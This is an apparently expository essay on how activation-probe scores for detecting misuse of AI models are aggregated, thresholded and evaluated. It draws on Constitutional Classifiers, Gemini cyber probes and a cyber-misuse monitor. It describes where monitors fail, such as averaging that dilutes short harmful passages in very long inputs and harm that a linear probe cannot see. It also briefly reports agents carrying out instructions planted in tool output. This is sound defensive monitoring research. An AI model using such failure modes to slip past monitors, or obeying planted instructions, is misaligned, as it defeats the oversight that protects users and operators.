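A probe produces thousands of token scores for a conversation, which the operator must turn into a single decision. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares four ways of combining the scores: the average, the maximum, the last token's score alone, and a weighted average. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, averaging works badly on long inputs because a short harmful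 passage hardly changes the average. They instead use the highest value of a moving average, which at each token is half the new score plus half the previous moving average.

Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −3. One harmless text has a single token that scores 6, and two harmful texts each contain a 20-token passage in which every token scores 5.

| Text | Average | Maximum | Highest moving average | Highest 10-token average |
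|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 1,000 tokens | −2.99 | 6 | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Harmful, 1,000 tokens | −2.84 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Harmful, 100,000 tokens | −3.00 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

The average ranks the long harmful text lowest, and the maximum ranks the harmless text highest. The last two methods separate harmful from harmless text at both lengths.

An operator sets the threshold by scoring harmless conversations and choosing a value that only an allowed share of them exceed. If the operator allows a 0.1% false-positive rate on 10,000 conversations, the threshold goes between the 10th and 11th highest scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used the same rate on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats.

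A small collection of harmless conversations can't support a strict threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026; a different Gao from the one who studied reward models) gives the minimum size. If the threshold is the highest of m independent harmless scores, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95 to the power m, which falls below 5% at m = 59. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299 harmless conversations, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Several attempts at the same task don't count as independent. A threshold certified this way limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any misuse.

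### One high token in a long text

Taking the maximum selects the most extreme score in a text, and a longer text has more chances to produce one by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold and tokens are independent, a text of n tokens raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

The chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. Keeping it at 1% for texts of 100,000 tokens would require that only about one token in ten million exceed the threshold.

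Real tokens aren't independent, since neighboring tokens share most of their context. Gao points out that without independence, the false-positive rate for a text of n tokens can lie anywhere between the rate for one token and n times that rate. For the 100,000 tokens in this example, the range is 0.001% to 100%. The operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole texts of realistic length.

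Smoothing a probe's scores and weighting its training loss can both reduce the effect of stray tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged their probe's logits over 16 tokens during training and used a moving average afterwards. They also weighted each token's training loss by exp(smoothed logit), so a token with a smoothed logit of 2 counted about 148 times as much as one at −3. This weighting pushes down the scores most likely to cause false alarms, the highest ones in harmless conversations. It also lets the probe give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation, even though the whole conversation is labeled harmful. Each technique improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate, and using both worked best.

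Smoothing does little to reduce errors that last longer than the window. If a probe wrongly gives high scores to hundreds of consecutive tokens in a long log file, their average will be high too.

### When nearly all alarms are false

When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. The table assumes a million requests and a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones.

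| Harmful requests | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The monitor is equally good in the first three rows, and only the share of harmful requests changes. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their probes on sets that were half positive, as in the first row. This is a fair way to compare probes, but it doesn't show how often an alarm would be right in ordinary use.

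For this reason, a probe's alarm usually triggers a closer look instead of a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* sent about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of the probe's alarms. Most of these refusals may still be false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, only a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

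The final score in that system is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. Their errors were more independent than those of a pair of language-model classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked well. But in a weighted sum, an extreme probe score can outweigh the second classifier's. For example, a probe logit of 10 and a classifier logit of −8 combine to 1.9, which still favors "harmful".

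### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short inputs and tested them on other kinds, including long inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long inputs by adding code from public repositories to short requests.

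The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error instead of fixing a false-positive rate. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, but one on a harmless security question counted less than a missed attack because they considered some of these false alarms acceptable.

The probes differed mainly in how they combined tokens:

- The linear baseline averages the scores of all tokens.
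- An attention probe learns a weight for each token as well as a score, and takes the weighted average.
- MultiMax has several scoring directions, called heads. It takes each head's maximum over all tokens and adds up the results.
- The rolling probe takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest one.

| Classifier | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
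|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Trained as attention, used as MultiMax | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
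| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probes perform similarly on short inputs, but on long ones the two that average over the whole text miss nearly every attack, and some maximum-based probes flag a large share of harmless inputs.

A weighted average fails on long inputs because the small weights on ordinary tokens add up. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they have 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token text, but only 3% in a 100,000-token text and 0.3% in a 900,000-token one.

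There are other ways to handle long inputs. A different version of MultiMax flagged only 7.8% of the long harmless inputs. Training the attention probe on long inputs fixed its problem, but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe for further work because it did well without the extra compute.

The rolling probe handled other shifts less well. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. No classifier was best on every kind of input.

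The team also combined the probe with a language model. The combined system accepts the probe's decision if the score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining inputs to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of inputs, the weighted error was lower than with either one alone, although the uncertainty was large. This is evidence that extreme probe scores are often reliable on data like the test set. However, nothing checks the highest scores, so the design depends on them staying reliable when the traffic changes.

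### A monitor for cyber misuse

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so a token's score can reflect something said much earlier. They trained it on about a million labeled passages, each containing one request, action or explanation.

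A chunk's score is its highest token logit, without smoothing. Taking the maximum caused many false alarms in some of the Gemini probes but works well here, probably because the training loss concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk. The probe therefore learns to avoid isolated spikes in harmless text.

Requests and the model's answers have different typical scores, so each role gets its own reference threshold. The monitor subtracts that threshold from the chunk's score to get a margin, and flags the conversation if any margin reaches an offset that is the same for both roles. The researchers chose the offset so that the monitor flagged at most a set share of harmless validation conversations. For example, if the thresholds are 2 for requests and 1 for answers, and the offset is 1, a request that scores 2.5 has a margin of 0.5 and isn't flagged, while an answer that scores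 2.2 has a margin of 1.2 and is flagged. The answer's score is lower but is stronger evidence, because such scores are rarer among harmless answers than among harmless requests.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations when its offset was set for 5% false alarms. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7% of the chunks at the same setting. But the three language models tested did better than the probe on isolated requests at low false-positive rates.

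Higher scores were better evidence of harm in this test, as is usually assumed. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe flagged 80.2% of harmful conversations and 0.98% of harmless ones, so alarms were about 82 times as common among the harmful ones. At the looser 5% setting, it flagged 94.1% and 5.44%. The additional alarms therefore covered 13.9% of harmful conversations and 4.5% of harmless ones, making them only about 3 times as common among the harmful ones. But this comparison groups together all scores above the stricter threshold, so we can't tell from it whether the very highest scores are the most reliable.

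The same threshold gave very different false-positive rates on different data:

| Harmless conversations | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 0.56% |
| Synthetic red-teaming conversations | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake (vendor data) | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (vendor data) | 19.3% |

The last figure is uncertain, with a standard error of nearly nine points, but the overall range is too wide to be chance. The first row is the most reassuring for ordinary users, since some of those coding sessions reached a million tokens. Even there, the rarity of harmful sessions would make most alarms false. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe caught the same share of harmful sessions as in the main test, about 2% of alarms would be correct at the 5% setting and about 8% at the 1% setting, where the probe flagged only three of the 3,217 coding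 sessions.

False alarms may also cluster within conversations. The probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless conversations, which averaged about 13 chunks each, judging by the reported totals. If the errors were independent, the probe would flag about 10% of these conversations, but it flagged 5.44%. Some of that gap comes from differences in length, since a few long conversations can contain many of the chunks.

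In conversations that contained harm somewhere, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless. Its memory may have kept scores high after a harmful request, or some of the labels may have been wrong. Alfano and colleagues read some of these chunks and found that many looked harmful, but they don't give a count, so it is unclear how many of the 21.0% were real errors.

### When a good probe makes a poor alarm

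Researchers often summarize a probe by its AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds, but an alarm uses only one, usually a strict one. Suppose every harmful case scores higher than 92% of harmless cases but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold that permits a 5% false positive rate catches none of the harmful cases, while one that permits 10% can catch all of them.

Gao found a real case much like this in a test of AI agents that had read a tool's output containing planted instructions. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One version had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attempt was harmful. The study's main version detected two.

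The thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms also gave more than intended. The main probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined it with information from the text did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the test cases probably differed in some way that affected the scores.

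The test was small, with only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum the study had set. It also counted ten attempts at each task as one case, so an alarm on any one of ten harmless attempts made the whole case a false alarm. The rates would be different for an agent that tries each task once.

Probes did better in two of the audit's other tests. For recognizing high-stakes requests, a text-only monitor caught 38% of them at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised this to 64%, with fewer than 1% false alarms. For predicting refusals, adding activations raised detection from 61% to 72%. Despite these large gains, neither monitor reached the 80% that the audit required. A fourth test had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms at all, so reporting a false-positive rate of zero would have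 been misleading.

A probe with a higher AUROC isn't necessarily a better monitor. In an exploratory experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe for low false-positive rates. Its AUROC was lower than the original probe's (0.918 versus 0.934), but at the 10% false-positive setting, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version designed for the 5% setting did worse than the original, so this kind of training doesn't reliably help. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues address the same problem by comparing classifiers only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

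### Acting on a probe's score

An operator should measure false alarms separately for short and long conversations, and for requests and answers. An overall rate of 1% could mean 0.1% on the short conversations that make up most of the traffic and 30% on long ones. If there are too few long conversations to certify a threshold for them, it is better to send the flagged ones to a second classifier than to block them automatically. The operator should also recheck the thresholds whenever the monitored model changes, because the probe reads that model's activations.

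Reviewers should review alarms across the full range of scores. The highest-scoring alarms may all come from one recurring artifact, such as a harmless file format that triggers the probe, which would make the monitor look useless, or from blatant misuse, which would make every alarm look correct. Sampling from each part of the range shows whether the share of correct alarms rises with the score. The sample should also include some conversations just below the threshold, where missed cases are easier to find than in random traffic. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

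A higher score is evidence of greater harm only if someone has tested that. The labels for the Gemini probes and the cyber-misuse monitor record only whether a text is harmful, not how harmful it is. A crude request for well-known malware may closely resemble the training examples and score 8, while an unusual question about a power plant's control system scores 3, even though the second could be far more dangerous. An operator who wants to handle the worst cases first could have experts rate the severity of alarms from each part of the score range. If the ratings don't rise with the score, the operator needs a separate classifier for severity.

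Alongside the score, a monitor needs a measure of whether the input resembles the probe's training data. One option is the prediction-error check that Yu and colleagues used for reward models. This check needs its own threshold. If it marks 1% of a million requests as unfamiliar, it adds 10,000 cases to examine, so a language model would probably have to read most of them first.

Best-of-n sampling can reasonably lower the score of an unfamiliar response and choose another, but a monitor must decide about every input. A high score on an unfamiliar input may be an extrapolation, since a linear probe's score can keep growing as activations move away from the training data. But a new kind of misuse would also be unfamiliar, so the operator can't dismiss the alarm. Suppose one unfamiliar input in 100 is harmful, and high scores are only five times as common among the harmful ones. About 5% of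 these alarms would be correct, compared with 0.9% in the earlier example with one harmful request in 10,000. A high score would be weaker evidence of harm here, but it would still justify a review because harm is more common among these inputs.

A low score on an unfamiliar input doesn't show that the input is harmless, because the probe may not respond to that kind of harm. A linear probe measures position along a single direction, so harmful content that changes the activations only in perpendicular directions doesn't change the score. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on synthetic conversations, it scored 0.70 on deployment and vendor data, compared with 0.84 after training on a mixture of sources, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Gemini attention probe gave low scores to 88% of the long attacks. It also raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs,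 so an operator who checked only the alarms would have thought it was working very well.
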